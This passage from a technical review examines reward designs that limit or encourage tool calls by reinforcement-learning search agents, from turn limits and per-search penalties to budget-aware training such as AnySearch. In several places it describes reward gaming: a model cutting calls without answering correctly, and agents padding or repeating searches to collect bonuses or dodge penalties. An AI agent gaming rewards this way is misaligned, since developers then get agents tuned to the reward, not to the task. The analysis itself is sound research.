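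The gap between the controller and the fixed limit of 50 also depends on when training stops. In the main comparison, the smaller model's best-of-eight score on AppWorld was 56.9% with the controller and 49.2% with the fixed limit. But Zhang and colleagues report that the fixed-limit run peaked at 56.5%. Much of its disadvantage may therefore come from getting worse after that peak, which developers could avoid by keeping the best saved version. These figures should be treated with some caution, because the peak listed for the gradual schedule, 50.4%, is below its score of 55.1% in the main comparison.

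The savings in computation are clearer early in training than at the end. With the controller, the agent reached a 50% success rate on AppWorld after 36.3 million tokens, 28% fewer than with the fixed limit of 50. By the time each run reached its peak, the saving was only 6%.

The settings would probably need to change for search agents. On the Wikipedia question sets, agents often make only two or three searches. If 90% of successes took at most three turns, a headroom of 10 would set the target at 13 turns, more than three times the limit of four that worked best for most of the methods Zhao and colleagues tested. For questions that take dozens of searches, the same headroom might be too small to allow the next group of longer, successful runs.

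## Charging or paying the agent for each search

A turn limit caps the number of searches but doesn't change the reward for using fewer, so an agent allowed ten searches has no incentive to answer a simple question after one. Developers can instead subtract from or add to the reward for each search. A penalty discourages searches that add little, but still allows a long search if it improves the answer enough to outweigh the penalty. A bonus encourages an agent that gives up too easily to keep searching. Most projects also keep a hard limit.

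### When another search is worth its price

The simplest charge subtracts a fixed amount λ for each search:

R = C − λN,

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and N is the number of searches. Under the stopping rule given earlier, further searches pay if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than their total charge. With λ = 0.05, one search that raises the chance from 60% to 70% pays, and one that raises it from 90% to 93% does not.

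The same charge per search, λ, cannot always suit both easy and hard questions. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1. An agent can answer an easy question from memory 90% of the time, and one search raises this to 93%. On a hard question, it has no chance without searching, but ten searches give it a 25% chance. λ must be above 0.03 to discourage the search on the easy question, but below 0.025 to make the ten searches on the hard question worthwhile.

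This is a problem only if the aim is to remove wasted searches without losing right answers. If λ reflects what a search costs relative to the value of a right answer, the agent is right to give up on the hard question. But the projects described here set their charges according to how they affect training, not according to actual prices.

GRPO adds another difficulty because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are wrong, and four of them searched twice while the other four didn't search. With a charge of λ = 0.05 per search, the rewards are −0.10 and 0, and the advantages are −1 and +1. Halving λ doesn't change these advantages. The group would have no effect on training without the charge, but with it the group trains the agent to search less on a question it can't yet answer.

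### Training with a fixed charge

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, first trained a search agent with a reward based only on its final answers. By step 50, almost every attempt included a search. The share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence kept rising, to about half. In tests, this share was lower for their finished GRPO agents, at 13 to 16%, but these agents searched on every question they could have answered from memory.

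Adding a fixed penalty for searching sharply reduced the number of searches. Accuracy was lower than with the outcome reward alone, and training collapsed around step 250. Tang and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to avoid necessary searches along with unnecessary ones. They report results for only one fixed penalty, and a smaller one might have done less harm.

The agent's need for search fell during training. It could answer 12.7% of the questions without searching at step 100 and 24.3% at step 300, so a charge based on what it knew at the start would become outdated.

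### Charging only for right answers

*Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents OTC-PO, which multiplies the reward for a right answer by an efficiency term that depends on the number of calls. A wrong answer scores zero however few calls the agent makes. When Wang and colleagues added the efficiency term to the reward instead of multiplying by it, the model learned to increase its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

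Multiplying also makes it easier for one penalty to suit different questions. With the reward C(1 − λN) and λ = 0.05, searching once on the easy question from the earlier example has an expected reward of 0.93 × 0.95 ≈ 0.88, less than the 0.90 for answering immediately. On the hard question, ten searches have an expected reward of 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 0.13, which is still above zero. The same penalty works for both questions because it only reduces the reward for right answers, and a wrong answer earns zero however many searches the agent makes. It would still fail on a question that needs 20 searches, since even a right answer would earn zero.

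With PPO, the factor in OTC-PO for an attempt with m calls is

cos(πm / (2m + c)),

where c is the maximum number of calls, which is four for search. With GRPO, the factor depends on n, the fewest calls in any right attempt at the same question so far. If n is zero, the formula is the same as for PPO. Otherwise it simplifies to

sin(πm / (m + n)).

A right answer then earns the following rewards:

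| Fewest calls so far (n) | 0 calls | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 4 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 2 | – | – | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Making one call more than the minimum, n, lowers the reward by 0.13 if n is one, but by only 0.05 if n is two. The scheme's weakness is that n can only fall. If the agent guesses the right answer in even one attempt without searching, n becomes zero, and from then on a careful attempt with two searches receives a reward of 0.71 instead of 1.

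Wang and colleagues compared OTC-PO with their own runs of Search-R1, using base Qwen2.5 models. The table gives exact-match scores, with the average number of searches in brackets:

| Model and algorithm | Natural Questions, outcome only | Natural Questions, OTC-PO | HotpotQA, outcome only | HotpotQA, OTC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, PPO | 40.3% (1.74) | 35.5% (1.01) | 27.9% (1.72) | 26.0% (1.03) |
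| 3 billion, GRPO | 40.4% (1.43) | 44.4% (1.01) | 31.2% (1.80) | 36.5% (1.39) |
| 7 billion, PPO | 44.9% (3.28) | 44.6% (1.04) | 38.0% (3.74) | 38.3% (1.46) |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 39.9% (1.70) | 44.4% (0.99) | 34.1% (2.11) | 36.6% (1.01) |

With the charge, the larger model trained using PPO made over 60% fewer searches, and its accuracy barely changed. Many of its searches had been unnecessary, since without the charge it used most of its four calls even on Natural Questions, where most questions are single-hop. The smaller model trained using PPO lost 4.8 points on Natural Questions. The gains with GRPO may come partly from more stable training, because the charge delayed the collapse that often ends GRPO runs.

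Wang and colleagues argue mathematically that the multiplied reward preserves accuracy, but they assume a model that can reach 100% accuracy. A real agent still faces a trade-off. In the PPO version, the first search multiplies the reward by 0.87, so searching increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer from, say, 50% to more than 58%. The discount in GiGPO has a similar effect.

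Outside question answering, results with this kind of charge are mixed. *ToolSciVer* (2026) trained a model to check scientific claims using visual tools. Adding the OTC term reduced calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and raised accuracy by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two test sets. *AdaTIR* (2026) tested OTC on mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could run code, and reports that exact match fell by as much as 14.2%. Its own method, which adjusts the charge to the difficulty of the problem, raised accuracy on one competition by 6.6 points while cutting calls by 44.4%. Both methods allowed at most one call in this comparison, so the results are weak evidence about charges on long searches.

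### A small payment for searching when the answer is wrong

A multiplied charge gives the agent no reason to search when all of its attempts fail. IKEA, from Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent*, adds a small payment for this case. A right answer earns

1 + 0.6 × (1 − N/3),

and a wrong answer earns 0.05 if the agent searched and zero if it didn't:

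| | 0 searches | 1 search | 2 searches | 3 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1.60 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An attempt in the wrong format scores −1, so the 0.05 bonus for searching is small by comparison. But in a group of wrong attempts, the bonus may be the only difference in reward. GRPO then scales that difference up, so it pushes the agent towards searching as strongly as a larger bonus would. A plain penalty for searching has the opposite effect.

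Half of the training questions were ones that the model had answered correctly from memory at least once in several tries ("easy"), and half were ones it had never answered correctly ("hard"). Huang and colleagues then removed parts of the method, using the three-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen2.5. These are the average exact-match scores on four question sets, each divided in the same way, with the average number of searches in brackets:

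| Version | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 70.4% (1.05) | 26.5% (1.10) |
| No payment for searching when wrong | 65.7% (0.56) | 25.8% (0.97) |
| Right answers only, no charge or payment | 67.7% (1.77) | 29.4% (1.94) |
| Full reward, trained only on easy questions | 66.6% (0.27) | 19.9% (0.72) |
| Full reward, trained only on hard questions | 63.0% (1.41) | 29.4% (1.47) |

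These averages correct two apparent errors in the paper, which lists scores of 0.21 and 0.35 where the neighbouring results suggest 21% and 35%. The published averages include these errors and so exaggerate the harm from removing the payment or training only on hard questions. For example, removing the payment lowers the overall score by about 2.6 points, not the reported 5.2.

The full reward raised accuracy on easy questions by 2.6 points and lowered it on hard ones by 2.9, compared with rewarding right answers alone. The overall score therefore stayed almost the same, while the agent made over 40% fewer searches. The search penalty removed some useful searches along with the wasted ones, as the example with easy and hard questions would suggest.

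Without the small reward for searching, nearly all of the lost accuracy was on easy questions, where searches fell by almost half. "Easy" means only that the model was right at least once, so it could often still benefit from searching. Huang and colleagues, however, think that without the reward, the model wrongly answers from memory on hard questions.

IKEA scored higher than Search-R1 in all four comparisons, and searched less in the three where the paper reports Search-R1's number of searches. The largest reduction was for the seven-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, from 1.85 searches to 0.91, while its score rose from 45.0% to 50.1%. This model searched more on hard questions than on easy ones. The other three versions searched about once on almost every dataset, which looks more like a fixed pattern than a response to whether the model could answer without searching. The prompt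 may also have reduced searching, since it includes the statement that "0 is preferable" for the number of searches.

### Charging only for unnecessary searches

Tang and colleagues use the current agent to decide which searches to charge for. For each training question, it makes four attempts without the search tool and four with it. The results determine the charge:

| Result | Charge on a right answer with N searches |
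|---|---|
| At least two attempts without search are right | 0.05 × N |
| No attempt without search is right, but at least one with search is | 0.05 for each search above the fewest used by a right attempt |
| Anything else | none |

The rest of the reward is the answer's F1, and the charge applies only if the F1 is 1. Suppose all attempts without search fail, and three of the four attempts with search are right, after 2, 3 and 5 searches. The right attempts get rewards of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.85. Their advantages are +0.74, +0.61 and +0.37, so training still reinforces the one with 5 searches.

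If all four attempts with search are right, using 2, 2, 3 and 5 searches, the attempt with 5 searches again earns a reward of 0.85, but its advantage is now −1.63. The penalty for each search therefore has the most effect on questions that the agent reliably gets right, where it is least likely to do harm.

Training begins with the F1 reward alone. The penalty for each search starts only when validation scores stop improving, so that the agent can first learn to search. *Act Wisely* (Yan, 2026) takes a similar approach with an agent that handles images, separating the accuracy and efficiency signals so that the agent learns to solve tasks before it learns to make fewer calls.

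Tang and colleagues compared their method with GRPO trained on F1 alone. A language model judged the answers, and the number of searches is in brackets:

| Model | Single-hop, GRPO | Single-hop, SAAS | Multi-hop, GRPO | Multi-hop, SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 54.0% (1.88) | 52.6% (0.80) | 40.8% (2.54) | 40.6% (1.36) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 56.7% (2.33) | 56.4% (0.77) | 45.2% (3.40) | 42.9% (1.12) |
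| Qwen3, 4 billion | 57.8% (1.68) | 57.4% (0.93) | 50.4% (2.61) | 49.3% (1.49) |

The agents made 43% to 67% fewer searches, and their average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.5 points. For the seven-billion-parameter model, nearly all the loss was on multi-hop questions. On MuSiQue, where every question has at least two hops, its searches fell from 3.63 to 1.30 and its score from 25.3% to 22.6%. Even this more selective charge seems to have removed some useful searches. One reason may be that a question counts as answerable from memory even if only half of the attempts without search are right.

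Delaying the charge mattered more than any other part of the method tested. Charging from the start lowered the three-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.8% to 40.9%. Using the untrained model to decide in advance which questions need search lowered the score to 42.8% from the same baseline.

### Setting a price for each task in advance

The fewest calls in a correct attempt is an unreliable standard, because a lucky guess can lower it. It also becomes stricter as the agent's attempts get shorter. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates, before training begins, how many calls each training task needs. A language model reduces a known successful attempt to its essential steps, and the number of those steps becomes the task's reference budget. With the standard settings, one more call near this budget lowers the reward by about 0.17 if the budget is three calls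 and by about 0.05 if it is ten.

The method also penalizes missing evidence. A correct answer given without any calls therefore gets the same reward as one given after finding all the evidence and using the whole reference budget, so a lucky guess gets no extra reward. Failed attempts get partial credit for the evidence they found, but never enough to score above a successful one. Ye and colleagues point out that subtracting a penalty for each step doesn't guarantee this ranking.

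The experiments trained Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters and tested each at two effort settings on GAIA, whose questions often require several tools. In five of the six combinations of model and setting, the trained model succeeded more often than the untrained one and made fewer calls. In the sixth, it succeeded equally often with 58.6% fewer calls. On four Wikipedia question sets, the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models kept or improved their accuracy with fewer calls, but the 9-billion-parameter model lost accuracy at both settings.

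In a comparison run with a conventional efficiency reward, the largest model drifted towards making no tool calls. Once all attempts at a question make the same number of calls, the penalty for calls is the same for each, so it can't lead the agent back to searching. To prevent this, CARE-PO adds a known successful attempt to each group of attempts. If most of the agent's own attempts fail, the added attempt scores above average, and training reinforces it.

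### Paying for longer searches

Some developers reward searching instead. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists a reward from a project called ReZero that the agent gets for each repeated search, with smaller amounts for later ones. In the survey's version of the formula, the agent's attempt needs only a valid format to earn this reward, so an agent could collect it by repeating searches that find nothing useful.

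*LexiHorizon* ties its bonus to the quality of the answer. A language model gives the answer a grade y of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the main parts of the reward are

R_acc = 0.9y

R_effort = min(0.005N, 0.15) × R_acc,

where N is the number of tool calls. The total for an attempt, before penalties and clipping, is as follows:

| Grade | No calls | 10 calls | 30 or more calls |
|---|---|---|---|
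| 1 | 0.900 | 0.945 | 1.035 |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.709 | 0.776 |
| 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.473 | 0.518 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A wrong answer earns no bonus, and extra calls can't lift an answer's reward above that of an answer with a higher grade. But the agent can still earn more by continuing to search after it has found the right answer. A right answer after five calls earns about 0.92, and 25 more calls would raise this to 1.035. Each repeated passage of text that the program detects lowers the reward by 0.05, up to a total of 0.5, but the agent could avoid this penalty by varying its extra queries. If clipping limited the total reward to 1, the bonus for a fully right answer would stop growing after about 22 calls.

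Dividing by the standard deviation makes padding more attractive than these small amounts suggest. If all 16 attempts at a question are fully right, and half make 10 calls while half make 30, the shorter attempts get an advantage of −1 and the longer ones +1. When all 16 fail, the bonus is zero for every attempt. The bonus can therefore have its strongest effect on questions the agent already answers reliably, and it has no effect on those the agent never gets even partly right.

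There is no direct evidence that this bonus helps, because all the agents in the paper's comparisons trained with it. The bonus stops growing at 30 calls, and the main agent averaged well over that. But the agent that kept old results in its context made only about half as many calls with the same bonus, so the bonus alone can't explain the main agent's longer searches.

### Choosing between a charge and a bonus

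If a charge or bonus applies only to correct answers, the agent can't use it to gain reward for a wrong answer, but it can still game the reward in other ways. With a charge, a correct guess from memory usually earns the most reward, even if the agent has found no evidence for it. If the charge is per call, an agent that can send several queries in one call could also reduce the charge without searching less.

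Charging for each search makes sense when an agent already answers well but searches on questions it could answer from memory. The results of Tang and colleagues suggest adding the charge only after accuracy has stopped improving. On hard questions, even charges that depend on whether the answer is correct can reduce accuracy, so developers should check accuracy on those questions separately.

A bonus is more suitable when an agent gives up on hard questions that more searching could solve. If the agent sometimes succeeds after a long search, a search bonus given only for correct answers can reinforce those attempts, although the final-answer reward already does so. If it never succeeds, it never receives that bonus. A small reward for searching when the final answer is wrong, as in IKEA, can at least keep the agent searching, but it doesn't distinguish useful queries from useless ones.

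An agent may need both penalties and rewards for searching, because it can search too much on easy questions and too little on hard ones. Before training, developers could estimate how many searches each question needs, as Ye and colleagues do, and penalize only the searches beyond that number. The estimate requires at least one successful attempt at each question, which is hardest to get for questions where agents tend to give up.

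## Telling the agent its budget and varying it between attempts

An agent trained with a fixed penalty for searching learns one set of search habits and keeps them wherever it is used. Developers may instead want a single agent that answers quickly when it has two searches and searches more thoroughly when it has fifty. That requires budget awareness, the ability to change how it searches to suit its budget. This is possible only if something in the agent's input depends on the budget.

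### What the agent can see

Developers can hide the limit, state the total at the start, or show a running count of what is left. In the notation used earlier, the policy π chooses an action a from the history h. If B is the total budget and b the amount left, the options are:

| | What the prompt shows | What the next action can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden limit | nothing | π(a given h) |
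| Stated total | B, at the start | π(a given h, B) |
| Running count | B and b, at every turn | π(a given h, B, b) |

If the budget is a number of searches and the agent has been told the total, a running count gives it no new information. Its earlier searches are in its context, so it could count them and subtract from the total itself. A running count does add information if the budget is in tokens, which a model can't easily measure, or if the program deletes old searches from the context.

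An agent trained under a hidden limit receives the same input when that limit changes, so it has no basis for changing its behaviour. This is why the Search-R1 agent that Zhao and colleagues trained with four turns made so little use of a higher limit.

An agent can't match its search to a varying limit if it isn't told what the limit is. Suppose it can answer a question after two searches and be right 20% of the time, or after six and be right 60% of the time. A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong or unfinished attempt scores 0. If the limit is two or six equally often, always searching twice averages 0.20, and always aiming for six searches averages 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30. Training then favours long searches, which fail whenever the limit is two. An agent that knows the limit can search twice when the limit is two and six times when it is six, which averages 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.40.

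### A running count without training

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) tested whether a running count helps existing models. Its agents had separate budgets for searching the web and opening pages. A standard agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped gaining accuracy on BrowseComp at a budget of about 100 calls per tool. It averaged only about 14 searches, and it reached a limit of 50 on fewer than 1% of questions. It usually stopped because it concluded that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck.

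The researchers then added the Budget Tracker, a short text after each tool result that lists how many searches and page visits the agent has used and how many it has left. The opening prompt also includes advice on adapting to the remaining budget. With at least 70% left, the agent should send three to five varied queries at once and open two or three pages. With 10% to 30% left, it should send one focused query and open at most one page.

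With 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the count from that of the advice. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp also show how the tracker affects spending:

| Agent | Budget per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Page visits | Cost per question |
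|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents |
| Standard | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0 cents |
| Standard | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 cents |

Liu and colleagues report that the agent with the tracker achieves similar accuracy to the standard agent with 40.4% fewer searches and 31.3% lower cost. The figures are correct, but they compare the tracker at a budget of 10 with the standard agent at a budget of 100. When both had a budget of 10, the agent with the tracker made 8% more searches, opened 82% more pages and cost 31% more. The saving therefore comes from the lower limit, which without the tracker cut searches to 7.87 and accuracy to 10.3%. Adding the tracker recovered the lost accuracy, apparently because the agent read more pages. The gain of 2.5 points is modest, given that the standard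 agent's accuracy at the higher budget varied by about 1.2 points between runs.

The tracker helped far more on a task where the call limit often constrained the agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, Gemini 3 Flash used an average of 46 of its 50 calls. The tracker raised the share of solved tasks from 36.8% to 55.4% with almost the same number of calls. Giving the agent ten extra calls instead of the tracker raised the share to 53.2%. The tracker probably helps by letting an agent finish its work before the program cuts it off, which matters little to an agent that stops after 14 of 100 searches.

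Easier questions may need so few searches that the agent has little budget to manage. In *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, McCleary and Ghawaly (2026) told six untrained models at every step how many searches and tokens they had left. On HotpotQA, the models' average accuracy was 56% with one search, 71% with two, and 75% with either three or no limit. Three of the six did worse without a limit than with three searches. These results show how many searches such questions need, but they can't show whether the count helps because every setting included it.

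### Planning and checking within a budget

Liu and colleagues also built BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling), a fuller system on top of the tracker. The agent first sorts the clues in the question into those that can suggest candidate answers and those that can only confirm one. It keeps a branching checklist of what it has tried and how much of the budget each step used. When it proposes an answer, a model with a separate prompt checks every condition in the question and decides, given the remaining budget, whether to accept the answer, continue or start again in another direction. If the agent starts again, it keeps a summary of what went wrong. Even after accepting an answer, BATS makes new attempts until one of the budgets runs out, and then a model picks the best answer.

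With 100 calls per tool, BATS scored 24.6% on BrowseComp, about twice the standard agent's 12.6%. But it made 87 searches per question and cost about $1.10, compared with 14 searches and $0.10 for the standard agent. Liu and colleagues also compared the two at similar spending by letting the standard agent make repeated attempts and take a majority vote. BATS was still more accurate. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, a variant of BATS that stops at the first accepted answer got over 37% right for about $0.23 per question. Majority voting cost more than twice as much for a similar score.

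On the English set, this variant scored 18.7%. Without the checking step it scored 15.4%, and without planning or checking it scored 14.6%, the same as the tracker alone. Much of the benefit of BATS therefore comes from how the system uses the budget information, especially from checking an answer while calls remain.

Other systems divide a budget between several lines of search. In *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling*, Daruki, Hsu and colleagues (2026) present CATS, which uses the remaining budget to decide whether to extend one attempt or run others in parallel. They report higher accuracy with fewer tool calls and lower cost. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) describes a method that sets a joint limit on tool calls and tokens and divides it across a tree of partial attempts, without training the model.

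### Judging how much budget a question needs

Telling an agent that it has four searches left is of limited use if it can't estimate how many more it needs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability to estimate remaining needs in five large models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. They recorded complete attempts, replayed them turn by turn, and asked the model at each turn to give a range for the tokens it still needed or to say that the task was impossible.

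On multi-hop questions from the Search-R1 setup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the most accurate ranges for how much more budget it would need, but they contained the true figure only 36.5% of the time on questions it went on to answer correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 answered more questions correctly, but its ranges contained the true figure only 23.1% of the time. Across all four kinds of task, which also included software repair, a box-pushing puzzle and warehouse management, every model underestimated the budget it still needed more often than it overestimated it. With 60% of the budget gone, the models still rated as feasible over 70% of the attempts that later failed.

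Ending an attempt as soon as the model declared it impossible saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed attempts, depending on the model. It saved almost nothing on the search questions, because most of those attempts ended within a few turns anyway.

### Making the budget matter in training

Training can teach an agent to respond to its budget, but only if the budget affects the reward. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld and BabyAI, neither of which involves searching for answers. The prompt gave the total budget at the start and the remaining budget after every turn. One set of agents, rewarded for completing the task however much they spent, saw the same numbers as the other agents but spent about the same amount whatever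 the budget.

Other agents received the reward only if they finished within the budget. They took more steps when the budget was larger, and they also handled budgets that had not come up in training. They made more function calls per step when the budget was smaller, about 1.9 with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 with 32.

The limit on function calls is the budget most similar to a search limit, and the agents adapted to it least. The number of calls they made depended strongly on how hard the task was and changed little with the limit.

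Lamb and colleagues also found that letting training attempts run past the budget and then scoring them zero worked better than cutting them off at the limit. When attempts could overrun, success within the budget averaged 3.3 points below the best method tested, compared with 7.6 points below when they were cut off. They argue that overruns give training something to discourage, so an agent that can see its budget can learn to finish within that particular amount instead of learning to stop early in general. Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per method.

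### How AnySearch trains one agent for many budgets

AnySearch, by Sun and colleagues, applies this idea to search agents. Training lasts 500 steps.

In the first 100 training steps, the budget falls from five to one, with 20 steps at each level. The falling budget is meant to teach the agent how to search while searches are plentiful, and then when to search as they become scarce. Besides showing the running count, the prompt makes the agent write out whether it has enough information and whether another search is worth making.

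In the remaining 400 steps, the count and the instructions disappear, and the prompt states only the total. The program now draws the budget at random and favours levels where the agent does badly. The probability of drawing budget b is

P(b) = 0.4 × gap(b) / (sum of all gaps) + 0.6 / 5,

where gap(b) is the difference between the agent's recent accuracy at b and at its best level. Suppose that accuracy is 30%, 34%, 36%, 38% and 40% for budgets of one to five. The gaps are then 10, 6, 4, 2 and 0 points, and the probabilities are about 30%, 23%, 19%, 16% and 12%. Fifty steps into this phase, the real averages were almost the same, at 30%, 24%, 19%, 15% and 12%.

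The budget changes between groups of attempts, but the five attempts in a group share both the question and the budget. Sharing the budget matters because GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. Suppose the agent answers a question correctly 60% of the time with five searches and 10% of the time with one. In a group split evenly between these budgets, the average reward would be 0.35. Before division by the standard deviation, attempts with five searches would have a mean advantage of +0.25 and those with one search −0.25, regardless of how well the agent used its searches. These differences cancel out over many groups, but they add noise to every update. With a shared budget, differences in reward come from the agent's actions and from chance. Lamb and colleagues group attempts by budget for the same reason.

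### The AnySearch reward

The reward has four parts:

R = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.15 × format + 0.05 × length + γ × R_tool.

Accuracy is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, format is 1 for correct tags, and length is zero or negative. R_tool is a bonus for saving searches, and only right answers can earn it. It is the product of two numbers:

- **R_abs** is the share of the budget left over, (B − N) / B, where N is the number of searches used.
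- **R_rel** compares the attempt with the other right attempts in the group. It is 1 for the one with the fewest searches and falls to about 0 for the one with the most.

With a budget of five and right answers after one, two and four searches, the bonus is as follows:

| Searches | R_abs | R_rel | R_tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | about 0 | about 0 |

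The weight γ is 0.3 times the share of right answers in the group. If the other two attempts are wrong, γ is 0.18. With correct tags and no length penalty, the right attempts receive rewards of 0.79, 0.72 and 0.65, and the wrong ones receive 0.15. The advantages are +1.06, +0.81 and +0.55 for the right attempts and −1.21 for each wrong one, so training still reinforces the attempt with four searches. If all five attempts are right, after 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 searches, the attempt with four searches has an advantage of −1.60. As with the penalty that Tang and colleagues use, the pressure to search less is greatest on questions the agent reliably gets right.

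A larger stated budget also reduces the penalty for each search. Each search lowers R_abs by 1/B, which is 0.2 with a budget of five and 0.5 with a budget of two. But R_rel doesn't depend on the budget and always favours the shortest successful attempt. An attempt that uses its whole budget never earns a bonus, so with a budget of one, only answers from memory can earn one.

### Accuracy at different budgets

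With a budget of five, AnySearch averaged 43.1% exact match over seven Wikipedia question sets with the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Search-R1 got 39.7%, and the strongest competitor, a step-level method called StepSearch, got 40.3%. AnySearch also beat the next best method by 2.4 points with both Llama 3.1 (eight billion parameters) and Qwen3-4B. Its lead over Search-R1 depends partly on which version of Search-R1 is used, since Jin and colleagues' own best seven-billion-parameter agent did as well as AnySearch.

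Sun and colleagues also tested BATS on the same small models without training. It averaged only 22.7% with Qwen2.5, so although BATS helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, it did not make up for the lack of training here.

Accuracy rose steadily with the budget, even at budgets of six to eight searches, which were not used in training. On Bamboogle, the Qwen2.5 agent scored about 38% with three searches, 40% with five and 42% with eight, while Search-R1 levelled off at about 37%. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the gain from five to eight searches is two or three more correct answers. Accuracy also rose with the budget for Llama on MuSiQue and Qwen3-4B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which are much larger sets.

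Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent has learned to search in proportion to its budget. Their own efficiency figures suggest otherwise. They report tool productivity, which is the number of right answers divided by the number of searches, so dividing accuracy by productivity gives the average number of searches per question. The table shows accuracy for the Qwen2.5 agents, with this average in brackets:

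| Question set | AnySearch, budget 4 | AnySearch, budget 5 | AnySearch, budget 6 | Search-R1, budget 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.6% (1.27) | 39.5% (1.17) | 39.8% (1.12) | 37.5% (1.77) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 35.1% (1.25) | 36.4% (1.21) | 37.2% (1.17) | 36.2% (1.66) |
| MuSiQue | 19.2% (1.25) | 20.5% (1.20) | 21.2% (1.18) | 17.4% (1.38) |
| Bamboogle | 38.4% (1.20) | 39.8% (1.22) | 40.8% (1.20) | 37.6% (1.78) |

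The agent made about 1.2 searches per question at every budget, and on three of the four sets the average fell slightly as the budget grew. The other two models behaved similarly. Raising the budget from four to six therefore didn't make the agent search more, and it is unclear why its accuracy still rises. It may distribute its searches better between questions, or the larger number in the prompt may affect its answers in some other way. Budgets of one or two would be a better test of whether it adapts, because limits that low could change its behaviour, but the efficiency figures don't cover them.

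The published examples don't settle the matter either. In the example with a budget of six, the question is when the people who captured Malakoff came to the region where Philipsburg is located. Search-R1 stopped after two searches and gave 1631, the year in which the Dutch founded Philipsburg. AnySearch identified the French as the captors, searched for French settlement in the region, found the right year, 1625, on its third search, and used a fourth to check it. The example with a budget of three uses a different and easier question, about the religion of the polio vaccine's inventor, which AnySearch answered after two searches. The difference in the number of searches could therefore come from the questions rather than the budgets.

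### What each part of the training adds

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 agents on HotpotQA, varying whether the agents saw the running count and its instructions during training. Agents that never saw them did worst. Agents that saw them throughout training but not in testing lost accuracy, especially at low budgets, which suggests that these agents had come to rely on them. Restoring the count and instructions for the finished AnySearch agent made almost no difference.

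They conclude that the agent tracks its budget internally. A simpler explanation is that it can count its own searches in the context, and because it averages 1.2 searches, whether it has three or four left rarely matters.

Both phases of training seem to matter, because 500 steps of either one alone gave lower accuracy that didn't rise steadily with the budget. Sampling all budgets with equal probability made the agent worse at low budgets. Sampling them only according to how poorly the agent did at each, with no minimum probability for any budget, made it worse at high budgets.

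On 2WikiMultiHopQA with Qwen3-4B, removing the bonus for saving searches lowered accuracy from 37.5% to 34.8%. Keeping the bonus at full weight for every question, instead of reducing it on hard ones, lowered accuracy to 35.4%. Surprisingly, a bonus for searching less raised accuracy, possibly because it lets the agent learn from groups where every answer is right.

### Does the bonus make the agent stop too early?

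Sun and colleagues checked for early stopping by comparing AnySearch with the version trained without the bonus. Both had a budget of five searches on the roughly 12,600 questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA:

| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the version without the bonus was right | 77 | 0.61% |
| – of these, AnySearch stopped with searches left | 41 | 0.33% |
| Only AnySearch was right | 417 | 3.32% |
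| Net gain for AnySearch | 340 | 2.70% |

Stopping early can explain at most 41 of the lost answers, because AnySearch used all five searches in the other 36. The bonus therefore did little harm compared with training without it.

This doesn't show that the agent rarely stops too early. Both versions failed on about 62% of the questions, and the comparison can't show whether more searching would have helped on those questions. The version without the bonus is also a weak baseline, because it averaged only about 1.5 searches. On MuSiQue, the AnySearch agents answered at most about a fifth of the questions correctly and left most of their budget unused. They may sometimes have stopped too early, but to find out, researchers would have to make them keep searching and see whether their answers improved.

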